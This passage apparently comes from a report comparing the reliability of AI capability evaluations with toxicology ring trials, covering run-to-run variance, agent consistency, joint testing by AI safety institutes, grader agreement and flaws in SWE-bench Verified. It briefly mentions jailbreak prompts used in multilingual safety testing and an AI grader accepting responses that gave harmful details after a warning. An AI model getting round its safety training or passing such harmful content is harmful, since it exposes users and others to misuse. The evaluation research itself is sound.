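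Two imaginary systems both average 58% on 200 tasks. The erratic one solves every task with probability 0.58, so T is zero and R is 0.58 × 0.42, or about 0.244. The steady one always solves 116 of the tasks and never solves the other 84, so T is 0.244 and R is zero. With one run, the formula gives both systems a standard deviation of 3.5 points. With ten runs, the standard deviation falls to 1.1 points for the erratic system but stays at 3.5 for the steady one.

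The steady system's 3.5 points are the uncertainty that would show up if the evaluator drew 200 new tasks of the same kind. Repeating the same tasks can't reveal it, because the system scores exactly 58% every time.

*How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) found that differences between tasks accounted for 59% to 95% of the variance on a programming benchmark, depending on the model. Even unlimited repetition could therefore remove only 5% to 41% of the variance, and reducing the rest would require more tasks.

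Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both and much of the difference in difficulty cancels out. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared a very large number of pairs of models and found that the remaining noise usually came more from the runs than from the questions. On the 164 programming questions in HumanEval, if evaluators run each model once and ignore the overlap in questions, two models that each score about 50% have to differ by about 11 points to reach the usual standard of statistical significance. If evaluators compare question by question and average over many runs, 2 to 4 points is enough. Meta and Reflection AI base their risk judgements on comparisons between models, so they could benefit from this method.

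### Accuracy on the test and accuracy on tasks like it

Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) name the two things an evaluator might be estimating. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on the fixed set of questions in a benchmark, while generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published their report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3.

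Keller and colleagues analysed the results of 22 models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (a subset of the GPQA science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (largely reasoning problems) and Global-MMLU Lite (knowledge in several languages). NIST's *New Report*, which announced the work, shows the results for GPQA-Diamond. The uncertainty was larger for generalized accuracy, as expected from the formula, and some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Many evaluators calculate uncertainty by dividing the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. NIST considers this valid for generalized accuracy, but it overstates the uncertainty for benchmark accuracy.

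Keller and colleagues recommend another method, the generalized linear mixed model, which estimates the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the AI models together. It gave narrower ranges for generalized accuracy but requires more assumptions, some of which evaluators can check. It also separates the variance between questions from the variance within them. A set of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about small tables of data and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. Compared with the logic problems, their results on the table problems varied less when the same question was repeated but more from one question to another.

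Evaluators of dangerous capabilities nearly always want generalized accuracy. Reflection AI ran Beam three times on 107 virology questions and reported 52%, but the concern is Beam's accuracy on virology questions like these in general. By the formula above, the standard error for that accuracy is between 2.8 and 4.8 points, depending on how much of the variance came from the runs. This range is a little optimistic because it treats the questions as a random sample from a larger collection, and benchmark writers rarely sample their questions that way. They may also struggle to write a second set of equal difficulty. On GPQA-Diamond, the difficulty that question writers assigned was only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the 22 models.

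### How consistent are AI agents?

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The benchmarks were GAIA, which has 165 tasks that involve browsing the web and handling files, and τ-bench, which simulates airline customer service. They ran every task five times, at temperature zero where the model supported it. They also reworded the instructions, changed data formats and made tools fail.

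Their twelve measures fall under four headings. Consistency is whether the agent does the same thing when a task is repeated, robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions, predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its success, and safety is how often and how badly it breaks rules. Consistency is closest to what toxicologists measure when they repeat a test within one laboratory. Predictability has no equivalent for a chemical, because it concerns the agent's knowledge of itself.

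The measure of outcome consistency is (2p − 1)² averaged over the tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task gets 1 for it, and the airline agent that approves three refunds in five gets 0.04. With only five runs per task, the measure somewhat overstates consistency, since an agent with a 50% chance of success on each run would average 0.2 instead of 0.

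Outcome consistency was low for all the models. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Most handled failing tools and changed data formats well, but many were still sensitive to harmless rewording of their instructions. Over 24 months of releases, a combined score for consistency, robustness and predictability rose only slightly, while accuracy improved much more. The combined score made moderate gains on τ-bench and almost none on GAIA. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, improved noticeably, and the newest models broke fewer rules.

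Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models vary more because they have more ways to solve a task. Smaller models may also score well on outcome consistency because a weak model that fails a task every time gets a perfect score.

The study is fairly narrow, since it uses only two benchmarks and a single test setup for each. Only 26 of the original 50 τ-bench tasks were usable, because other researchers had found errors in the other 24. These errors were a fault in the test method that looked like a property of the test item, in this case the agent. When Rabanser and colleagues compared the full set with the corrected one, they found that the errors had made agents look overconfident, because an agent that was sure of a right answer lost marks when the answer key was wrong.

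Rabanser and colleagues argue that inconsistency is likely to remain a problem as agents improve. They accept that an agent that always succeeds is also perfectly consistent, but researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve, so agents are likely to stay well short of perfect on the tests that people use. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), they ask NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement in its guidance on benchmarks. The draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

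### Agreement near a cutoff

Toxicologists have a minimum standard for agreement within a laboratory. OECD's performance standards for skin irritation tests require a laboratory to test 20 reference chemicals three times each, with a different batch of tissue for each run and enough time between runs. The classifications from the three runs must agree for at least 90% of the chemicals.

OECD's *Validation Study Report and Independent Peer-Review Report* (2021) reports that a Korean tissue called KeraSkin met this standard. Two laboratories put all 20 chemicals in the same class every time, and a third did so for 19. The exception was di-n-propyl disulphide, which left 38%, 38% and then 63% of cells alive, when the cutoff between classes was 50%.

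The readings themselves were not very consistent. Isopropanol, for example, left between 65% and 99% of cells alive. The classes agreed because nearly all the readings were far from the cutoff, and none of the 180 final readings fell between 42% and 61%. The protocol also requires a laboratory to repeat the test if a reading falls between 45% and 55%, and if the two results disagree, to run a third test and use the majority result. The three laboratories needed this rule once.

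An AI system may well score closer to a cutoff than that. If the erratic system, which solves each task with probability 0.58, is run on an evaluation with 200 tasks and a cutoff of 60%, its score has a standard deviation of about 3.5 points. The cutoff is then little more than half a standard deviation above the system's average score, and the system reaches it in about 31% of runs. Two runs agree if both reach the cutoff or both miss it. The chance of that is 0.31² + 0.69², or about 57%, compared with 50% for two tosses of a fair coin.

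All three runs would agree only about 36% of the time, but comparing this directly with OECD's 90% would be unfair, because agreement depends on the items being tested as well as on the test. A similar system that solved each task with probability 0.40 would practically never reach the cutoff, so its runs would almost always agree. If 17 of 20 systems were that far from the cutoff and the other three were as erratic as the first, the evaluation would meet the 90% standard on average.

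The toxicologists' rule for close calls would help only a little. If evaluators went with the majority of three runs, two such verdicts on the erratic system would agree about 65% of the time. Averaging the three scores would raise agreement to about 72%, because the average reflects how far each score was from the cutoff and a majority vote does not. Evaluators would have to average the scores from nine runs to get agreement above 90%.

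Rerunning the steady system on the original 200 tasks would not help, because it misses the 60% cutoff every time. On a fresh set of 200 tasks, however, it has the same 31% chance of reaching the cutoff. Evaluators would need more than 1,600 tasks in each fresh set for the verdicts to agree 90% of the time.

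## Do different evaluators get the same result?

Different AI evaluators can get different results from the same model and the same questions. In late 2024, government institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave one model the same school mathematics problems, and their first scores ranged from 89.9% to 96.4%. Most of the gap came from the software around the model. Toxicologists use ring trials to find problems like this before regulators rely on a test. AI evaluators have held three joint exercises that resemble ring trials in some ways, but none would meet toxicologists' standards.

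### How a ring trial works

The manager of a ring trial, who often works for a government agency or a validation centre, chooses and codes the chemicals and sends them to several laboratories, often three or four. Each laboratory tests every sample, usually several times, and the manager compares the results. The manager decides beforehand how much agreement is enough. For tests that sort chemicals into two classes, *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* mentions targets of 85% agreement within a laboratory and 80% between laboratories.

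Before the coded samples go out, the laboratories practise the method and report anything unclear in the protocol. Nobody can change the protocol after that, so a problem left in it can make the whole trial fail.

Some of these problems would be hard to find in a single laboratory. In one trial of a test for cell death, the most experienced laboratory got different results from both the lead laboratory and a newcomer because it had been adding a treatment to its culture plates that made the cells less sensitive. In a trial of a stem cell test, laboratories ordered plastic dishes by supplier and order number, as instructed, but clumps of cells that should have floated stuck to the plastic. The manufacturer had probably sterilised the dishes differently for the American market, which the protocol's writers didn't know to warn about.

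The most expensive example is a US validation of a test that uses MCF-7 cells. These cells come from a human breast cancer and multiply when exposed to oestrogen, so they can show whether a chemical mimics or blocks the hormone. According to Harrill, the project ran from 2004 to 2011 and cost more than $4 million, about ten times as much as a typical validation study. It ended because the laboratories could not reproduce one another's results. *Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology* puts the agreement between them at 14 out of 26, or 54%. Harrill attributes the disagreement to a relatively "minor" difference in procedure.

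### The joint testing exercises

The closest AI counterparts are the joint testing exercises of the network formerly called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which met in San Diego in 2025. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) examined each institute's part in the three published exercises and found no later ones.

| Exercise | Who ran the models | Models | Tasks | Kept the same |
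|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, 2024 | US, UK and Singapore | Llama-3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | Model and questions |
| Languages, 2025 | Singapore, with Japan repeating the Japanese tests and Australia the Mandarin ones | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages | Models, prompts and settings |
| Agents, 2025: fraud and data leaks | Singapore, with France and South Korea running variations | Two unnamed models | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Tasks, tools and settings in the main test |
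| Agents, 2025: hacking | UK, EU and Australia | Two unnamed open models | 119 tasks | Tasks and baseline settings |

In the pilot, the US, UK and Singapore institutes tested the model on mathematics problems from a benchmark called GSM8K. All three showed it eight worked examples and had it reason step by step (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The US and Singapore used the same eight examples, but Singapore's score was 89.9%, against 96.4% for the US and 94.8% for the UK. The institutes shared their code, read the transcripts together and found that they had extracted the answers differently and set different limits on how much the model could write. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

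The UK's score was still 1.6 points below that of the US. This remaining gap may well be real, perhaps because the UK used different worked examples. The reported margins of error, 0.6 and 0.5 points, make it look borderline, but such margins usually allow for a different draw of questions, and here the questions were the same.

The institutes got a wider range of scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. They had deliberately written different prompts to see how much prompting mattered. The model scored 73.3 out of 100 in the UK's test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 82.7 in the US's. The US had the model reason before answering and spent more time refining the instructions. These results show how sensitive the score is to prompting, but they are little evidence of whether the institutes could reproduce each other's results if they tried.

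The mathematics result is better evidence, but a ring trial manager would have objected to how the institutes reached agreement. They met weekly, could see one another's scores and fixed the software after finding a gap. That is a sensible way to practise a method, but a proper trial would then have frozen the code and started again with fresh questions. The institutes could also have missed an error common to all three, because it would not have caused a disagreement for them to investigate.

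In the languages exercise, the institutes tested whether models refuse harmful requests in other languages as well as they do in English. The requests concerned crime, privacy and intellectual property, and some used jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting round a model's safety training. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) explains that Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Japan and Australia each repeated one language with the same settings but slightly different computing environments. The reported results come from single runs, after the institutes tried three runs in English and two in Japanese and judged them consistent enough. The manager of a ring trial would have defined how consistent the results had to be before the runs began.

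The other institutes mainly translated the prompts and graded the responses in their own languages, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in results comes from the language or the institute. For example, one model gave similar answers in English and French about how someone might disable copyright enforcement. The French grader thought the answer contained usable instructions, but the English grader did not. Canada's graders judged the Cantonese responses under Canadian law. One prompt was meant to tempt the model into infringing the copyright on *The Waste Land*, but the copyright on T. S. Eliot's poems expired in Canada in 2016, so the prompt no longer tested for infringement. Vij and colleagues attribute more than 80% of the mismatches between English and other languages to real differences in the responses, so differences between graders could account for up to a fifth.

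The languages exercise also had a cybersecurity part, which the UK ran. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) notes that members had learned from the pilot and agreed on prompts and software at the start. This saved time, but because only one institute ran the tests, the cybersecurity part could not show whether another would get the same scores.

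The hacking part of the agents exercise came closer to a ring trial. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia started from a shared baseline, with the same two models, tasks and tools, ten attempts at each task, a temperature of 0.7 and a limit of 2.5 million tokens. Each institute then changed different settings to test their effects. Higher temperatures made one model worse (Model E in the detailed results, but Model F in the closing summary), while rewording the prompt or removing a tool had no significant effect.

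The exercise could have shown how well three institutes agree, but its designers wanted to study the settings. Their statistical model has terms for the benchmark, the AI model and the settings, but not for the institute. If Australia's scores had been consistently lower than the UK's, the difference would have appeared as an effect of whatever settings Australia was varying.

Institutes that share software will also agree closely when that software is flawed, a problem toxicologists rarely face. The instructions for one hacking task named a file "encrypt.txt" when it was called "encrypt.py", which caused four of the ten attempts to fail. On another task, both models failed all ten times, and in the transcript that the institutes examined, the agent could not download a file that opened normally in a web browser. The stem cell laboratories discovered the problem with their dishes only because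 they did not all use the same dishes.

In all three exercises, the institutes knew which models they were testing. This matters less than it would in a toxicology laboratory, since the software presents questions in the same way whatever the model is called. But people still decide whether a low score looks like a bug, and they may look harder for bugs when they expect a model to do well. The institutes also had no need for a pass mark, because nobody was deciding whether to accept or reject an evaluation. The network's *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025) describes the aim of the agents exercise as improving testing methods.

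On this evidence, the pilot was more like the practice phase of a ring trial. The languages exercise included a small repeat study in two languages. The fraud and data leak tests were like one laboratory running a test and many graders scoring the results. Only the hacking baseline had the basic design of a ring trial, but the institutes used it for another purpose.

### When graders disagree

Evaluators can also disagree about what a transcript shows. A mathematics answer is easy to mark, but deciding whether a response about hacking gives real help takes judgment. When an AI model does the grading, evaluators often have people check the grades.

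The percentage of verdicts on which two graders agree can be misleading. If each grader accepts 90% of responses at random, they will still agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 when the graders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would produce.

In Japan's part of the languages exercise, human graders judged one model's responses to 400 Japanese prompts and found 81 unacceptable. The AI grader rejected only 41, all of them among the 81. The two therefore agreed on 41 unacceptable and 319 acceptable responses, or 90%. Graders rejecting responses at random at these rates would agree 73.7% of the time, so kappa is (0.900 − 0.737) / (1 − 0.737), or about 0.62.

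For the second model, agreement was higher, at 95%, but kappa was lower, at about 0.52. The humans rejected only 30 responses, so chance alone would produce about 90% agreement. The AI grader missed 40 of the 81 unacceptable responses from the first model and 19 of the 30 from the second. This is the most worrying result, and neither agreement nor kappa shows it. The grader often accepted responses that began with a warning but then gave harmful details.

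Across the languages exercise, AI and human graders disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu and 10.6% in Mandarin, and on no more than 5% in four of the ten languages. Disagreement was higher in the fraud and data leak tests, where the graders had to follow an agent through a series of actions. Depending on the language, one AI grader disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks and the other on 23% to 41%. The models, tasks and graders had all changed, so the difficulty of judging agents may not explain the whole increase. Some cases were clearly harder, though, such as when an agent began a malicious task and then paused to ask a question. The humans counted this as a failure, while some AI graders let it pass because the agent had not finished.

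The two AI graders were usually more lenient than the humans, though both were stricter in Mandarin. They were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Newer models may grade better than these did in 2025, but institutes will still need to check them in each language and on each kind of task. If every institute uses the same AI grader, their scores may agree closely but contain the same mistakes.

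The human verdicts are an uncertain standard too. Korean reviewers often disagreed on borderline cases, and one reversed a verdict on a second look. A single person graded all the Telugu responses. In the languages exercise, the graders could see which model had written a response and what the AI grader had decided, which may have biased the human verdicts towards the AI's. Seah and colleagues report that the AI verdicts were kept on a separate sheet in the agents exercise. Australia, Japan and South Korea also checked Singapore's grading of the English tasks. Measuring agreement between institutes properly would require each institute to grade the same responses without seeing anyone else's verdicts.

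### Are ring trials worth the cost?

Toxicologists disagree about how often they need ring trials. In *A framework for establishing scientific confidence in new approach methodologies*, van der Zalm, Barroso and colleagues (2022) argue that ring trials are slow and expensive, and that validation has become more rigid than the OECD's guidance intended. If only one laboratory will use a test, they would check whether that laboratory can repeat its own results. If others will use it, a second laboratory could learn the method and try it on a few coded chemicals. They add that a ring trial may measure the laboratories' skill more than the test's quality. Van der Zalm works for the PETA Science Consortium, which wants regulators to accept alternatives to animal tests sooner, and several co-authors work for the OECD or US agencies.

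They also point out that some older animal tests, which were never formally validated, turned out to be poorly reproducible. They think a new test should not have to be more reproducible than the animal test it replaces.

This approach has influenced US policy. In 2024 ICCVAM, the US government's interagency committee on alternatives to animal testing, published a report on validating new methods. Ryman and Becker (2025), in *Reproduction of the human relevant potency threshold*, say that van der Zalm and colleagues strongly influenced the report. Its framework starts with how regulators will use a test, then covers the test's biological relevance, technical quality, data and independent review. Reproducibility is one of eight things to document under technical quality. Ryman and Becker, who work for the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, compare the ICCVAM framework with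 the council's own and regard both as alternatives to traditional validation.

*Avoiding a reproducibility crisis in regulatory toxicology*, written mostly by scientists from chemical and consumer goods companies, responds that making ring trials optional is "simply not an option". If regulators stop trusting tests done elsewhere, companies will have to repeat them for each country, perhaps on animals. Ring trials are also not always the main cause of delay. One skin allergy test finished its ring trial in early 2010, after less than a year, but the OECD didn't adopt it until 2015. A fish cell test took less than two years of laboratory work, and adoption took another five years.

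The trial in which an experienced laboratory had changed its protocol is a good answer to the objection about laboratory skill. The laboratory was at fault, but a regulator who receives results from many laboratories needs to know how easily they can go wrong. Defenders can say the ring trial in the MCF-7 case stopped regulators from adopting an unreliable test, while critics can say an early trial in a second laboratory might have revealed the same problem for much less than $4 million. Harrill uses the case to argue for checking whether a test is ready before an expensive study begins.

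The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Defenders accept that a trial can be small if it measures quantities instead of sorting chemicals into classes. The fish cell test needed only six chemicals in five laboratories. Harrill reports that some recent studies used two or three laboratories. The draft criteria for the revised OECD guidance would have developers describe how the method transferred to at least one other laboratory.

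### Repeating an AI evaluation

The critics' argument about cost is weaker for AI evaluations. The three institutes in the pilot tested their model, found the main cause of their disagreement and corrected it within about two months. Evaluations of agents take longer, and the institutes in the hacking exercise had time to try only two variations each of the prompts and tools. But evaluators don't have to ship living tissue across the Atlantic, and they can keep a complete record of what the model did.

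That record lets evaluators separate causes of disagreement that are mixed together in a toxicology laboratory. If two institutes grade the same transcripts, any difference comes from the grading. If they run the same code on different computers, they can see the effect of the computing environment, provided they do enough runs to allow for chance. If the second institute writes its own code from the protocol, they find out whether the protocol is complete. This last comparison is closest to what a ring trial tests, and the easiest to skip when everyone can copy the code. It also requires a protocol that stays the same across models, which is difficult if each model needs different prompting.

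AI evaluators therefore have less excuse than toxicologists for relying on a single institute. The second-laboratory check that van der Zalm and colleagues recommend would be a reasonable minimum. A second institute would repeat the evaluation on a few openly available models, identified only by code names, with a target for agreement set in advance. Governments that want to rely on one another's results, as OECD members do for chemicals, would have good reason to use more than two institutes, and could afford to do so for many evaluations.

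Access is a greater obstacle than cost. A laboratory can usually buy a chemical, but the developer of a closed AI model decides who may test it and for how long. Anyone could download most of the models that more than one institute ran in the joint exercises. The main exception was a closed model in the fraud and data leak tests. Singapore tested it first, and South Korea then ran it at different temperatures. Agreement on downloadable models would show that the institutes can follow the same method, but the concern is often about an unreleased closed model.

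Secrecy also makes ring trials harder. Evaluators may keep their questions private so that developers can't train on them, or because the questions are dangerous. Each institute that joins a ring trial makes a leak more likely. A trusted host could run the questions for everyone, but then the other institutes would be checking little more than the grading.

Adan and colleagues found that the institutes leading each exercise also ran the models, and that Canada and Kenya had no documented role in running a model in any exercise. Kenya wrote new fraud tasks for the agents exercise, but Singapore ran them and supplied the scoring tools. The documents don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role. Adan and colleagues recommend that participants get direct access to the models and lead at least one part of the work. They also looked at 12 African evaluation projects, and none documented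 access to a model before its release. Without that access, an outside evaluator can find a mistake in the developer's results only after the decision to release the model. To catch it earlier, at least one other institute would need the same access as the first evaluator and enough time to repeat the test.

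## Do AI evaluations cover and isolate the capability they name?

Few AI evaluations come with good evidence that they cover and isolate the capability they name. An evaluation can leave out part of the capability, as a virology quiz without images does. Its score can also depend on something irrelevant, such as whether the model puts its answers in the required format. Repeating the evaluation doesn't reveal either problem, because the same tasks are missing and the same formatting rules apply every time.

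### What benchmark writers report

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks for language models. The review started with 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and a small OpenAI model then screened out papers that didn't fit, leaving 522 for 29 experts to check by hand.

Most of the papers (78.2%) defined the ability they meant to measure, but the reviewers judged nearly half of those definitions to be contested, so only about 41% of the benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave some evidence of construct validity, though even an argument that the design better captured users' intentions counted as evidence. Only 16.0% used statistical tests or uncertainty estimates to compare results.

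These counts are approximate. Two people reviewed 46 of the papers and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a measure similar to Cohen's kappa. The review also excludes benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which probably include many tests of dangerous capabilities.

Content validity depends on how benchmark writers choose their tasks. In 12.3% of cases they used only data that was easy to get, and in just 17.1% they did any random sampling. Convenient data can leave gaps that are hard to notice. For example, some benchmarks reuse questions from AIME, a mathematics exam with numbers chosen to be easy to work with because students can't use calculators. A model's score on these questions may not predict how it handles larger numbers.

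Answer format is a common irrelevant influence on scores. About a fifth of the benchmarks required a structured format such as JSON, which has strict rules about brackets and quotation marks. Four of the researchers, including Bean and Hafner, point out in *When high scores don't mean high intelligence* that a model that is bad at JSON could appear incapable of a wide range of other tasks. Evaluators can check for this by testing the format on its own with very easy questions, or by letting the model try again after a formatting error.

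Skills that the task itself requires are harder to separate. GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark used in the government institutes' pilot exercise, requires reading and arithmetic as well as reasoning. Bean and colleagues suggest letting models answer with a mathematical expression that the scoring software calculates, so that an arithmetic mistake doesn't count as a failure of reasoning.

Their eight recommendations are that benchmark writers define the ability, keep other skills from affecting the score, sample tasks systematically, explain the limits of reused data, prepare for leaked questions, compare models statistically, analyse the models' mistakes, and justify the claim that the benchmark measures the ability it is named for. Analysing mistakes is probably the easiest way to find irrelevant influences on the score. If a model's wrong answers on a virology quiz mostly come from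 misreading long questions, the score partly measures reading skill.

### Checking coverage of a dangerous capability

Evaluators can check how well a test covers a dangerous capability by listing the steps of the threat in general terms and marking which ones the tasks test. The table shows this for the Virology Capabilities Test, based on published descriptions of the test. The steps are illustrative, and specialists would divide them more finely.

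| Step | Does the virology quiz test it? |
|---|---|
| Planning the project | Barely, since the questions are about laboratory methods |
| Getting materials and equipment | No |
| Doing the laboratory work | Partly: it tests knowledge of methods but not whether the work succeeds |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Yes, though the text-only version leaves out problems shown in images |
| Using the result to cause harm | No, since the writers left out overtly hazardous material |

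The people who list the steps should do so before they see the tasks, because otherwise they may just describe what the test already contains. Two other people could then independently match tasks to steps, and the evaluators could measure how often the two agree.

Some gaps in an evaluation's coverage matter more than others. Suppose a project has five steps and someone using a model has a 90% chance of completing each. If the steps are independent and none can be retried, the project succeeds 59% of the time. If the chance at one step falls to 10%, the project succeeds less than 7% of the time. An evaluation that covers only the other four steps would give the same result in both cases.

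A high score on one step is weak evidence that a model makes the whole project possible. A low score can be more informative, but only if the step is necessary and the user can't get help with it elsewhere. Evaluators also have to deliberately leave some gaps in coverage, because writing realistic questions about the most hazardous steps could be dangerous.

Some toxicology tests cover only one step, such as the cell tests for hormone disruption. A chemical that acts on a hormone pathway in a dish may do nothing in an animal, perhaps because the liver breaks it down first, so toxicologists don't treat a positive result as proof of harm. The skin irritation test also covers only an early step, but regulators can use it to classify the whole effect because validators checked it on reference chemicals. Similarly, an AI evaluator who has tested one step can either make a claim only about that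 step or show that it predicts the rest.

### SWE-bench Verified

The programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified shows that a test's content can be flawed even after careful checking. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after engineers had reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier benchmark and kept 500. *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* explains that OpenAI wanted a better test for its Preparedness Framework, its policy for tracking dangerous capabilities.

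Each problem comes from a real report about one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code. Software then runs two sets of tests that the model can't see, one to check that the problem is gone and the other to check that everything else still works.

The "SWE" in SWE-bench Verified stands for software engineering, but the benchmark's problems cover only a small part of that work. *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025) reports that 87% of the problems are bug fixes and only 9% ask for new features. The engineers who reviewed the problems estimated that about 90% would take an experienced engineer less than an hour. Nearly half come from one project, the web framework Django. A model could therefore do very well without ever designing a system or interpreting a vague request.

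*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) calls this kind of problem a failure of task validity, which requires that success at the task be equivalent to having the capability. It also defines outcome validity, which requires that the evaluation pass a model if, and only if, the model has succeeded at the task. SWE-bench Verified turned out to have problems with outcome validity too.

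In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), published that February, the company reports an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model did not consistently solve in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests insisted on details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests looked for a function called "get_annotation", a name that appeared nowhere in the problem description.
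- In 18.8%, the tests checked for things the description hadn't asked for. One description covered a single bug, but the tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that o3 often failed, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, the 82 faulty ones make up 16% of the 500. Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025 that between 5% and 10% were faulty.

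OpenAI also found signs that some of the problems were in models' training data. It tested one model each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, and the model's written reasoning included information about that parameter from Django's later release history.

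The two defects make each other worse. When a test requires an arbitrary name, a model that has memorised the original fix will pass where a good programmer would usually fail. As models solve more of the sound problems, more of the remaining differences in their scores come from the faulty ones, where memorisation helps most. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and the research organisation Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

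The tests can also be too lenient. For *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), the evaluation organisation METR asked four maintainers from three of the projects to review 296 changes written by AI models. The reviewers didn't know whether a person or a model had written each change. They also reviewed human changes that the projects had already accepted, and would have accepted only 68% of them. Even after METR adjusted for this, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

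Whether that is a fault in the benchmark depends on what capability people think it measures. Some rejected changes didn't fix the bug or broke other code, but others were only badly written. METR notes that the models had one attempt and no feedback, so they might have done better with guidance. The result is a good reason not to assume that a model scoring 60% can deal with 60% of real bug reports.

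METR found much less evidence that the tests reject good work. Maintainers looked at failed changes for 27 problems and found a valid change for only one problem. The sample was small and may have included more cases where a weaker model had got the answer wrong.

In February, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, as a replacement, but it has since withdrawn that advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Even if the top model solved every sound task, it must also have passed about a third of the broken ones to reach 80.3%. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix can pass, and on others the model may have guessed or remembered what the tests required.

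### Evidence from the pattern of scores

Evaluators can also look for faults without reading the tasks, by comparing scores across many models. If two benchmarks both measure mathematical ability, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the other, which psychologists call convergent validity. Scores on the two should also correlate more strongly with each other than either does with scores on a history quiz, which is called discriminant validity. Otherwise, the scores might only reflect how good each model is at benchmarks in general.

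A latent factor model expresses this idea mathematically. For each AI model,

**x = Lf + e**

Here x is the list of the model's benchmark scores, and f is a shorter list of unobserved abilities, or factors. L is a table of loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each ability, and e is whatever affects one benchmark alone, such as an odd answer format or luck. Researchers estimate the loadings from how scores vary together across models.

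Suppose two mathematics benchmarks load 0.8 and 0.7 on a mathematics factor and on nothing else, while a history quiz loads only 0.1 on it. If the scores and factors are standardised and the factors are independent, the first mathematics benchmark should correlate 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 with the second and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 with the history quiz. Such correlations would be good convergent and discriminant evidence.

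Language models add a complication, since larger ones tend to be better at nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, therefore includes size in the model:

**f = w log n + u**

In this equation, n is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside an AI model. The weights w measure how much each ability grows with size, and u is the part of each ability that size doesn't explain. Kearns also transforms the scores to allow for lucky guesses and for the way accuracy levels off near 100%.

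The data came from a public leaderboard and covered 4,395 downloadable models on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard. In an ordinary factor model, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. In Kearns's version, the three largest factors accounted for 41%, 36% and 14%. They seemed to correspond roughly to simple counting and parsing, to reasoning and common sense, and to keeping track of several steps.

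Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was mostly a stand-in for size. The results don't really support this, because a version with the transformed scores but without size gave almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%). The transformation apparently broke up the dominant factor, although adding size did improve the two measures that balance fit against complexity.

Kearns tested prediction by leaving out each of the 19 parts in turn and estimating the models' abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the 80% of models that scored lowest on the omitted part to estimate how scores on it depended on those abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for an existing method and 3.561 for a prediction from model size alone.

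The improvement over the existing method was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from a single set of puzzles about the order of events. The "new" benchmarks were also multiple-choice tasks from the same collection as the others. Predicting how models perform as agents, or on open-ended questions, would be a much harder test.

### When one factor explains nearly everything

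Convergent evidence is easy to get if models that are good at one thing are good at everything. For example, scores on a virology quiz that mostly tests careful reading would still correlate well with scores on other virology tests, because the strongest models would score highest on all of them. The quiz scores would correlate about as well with scores on a mathematics exam.

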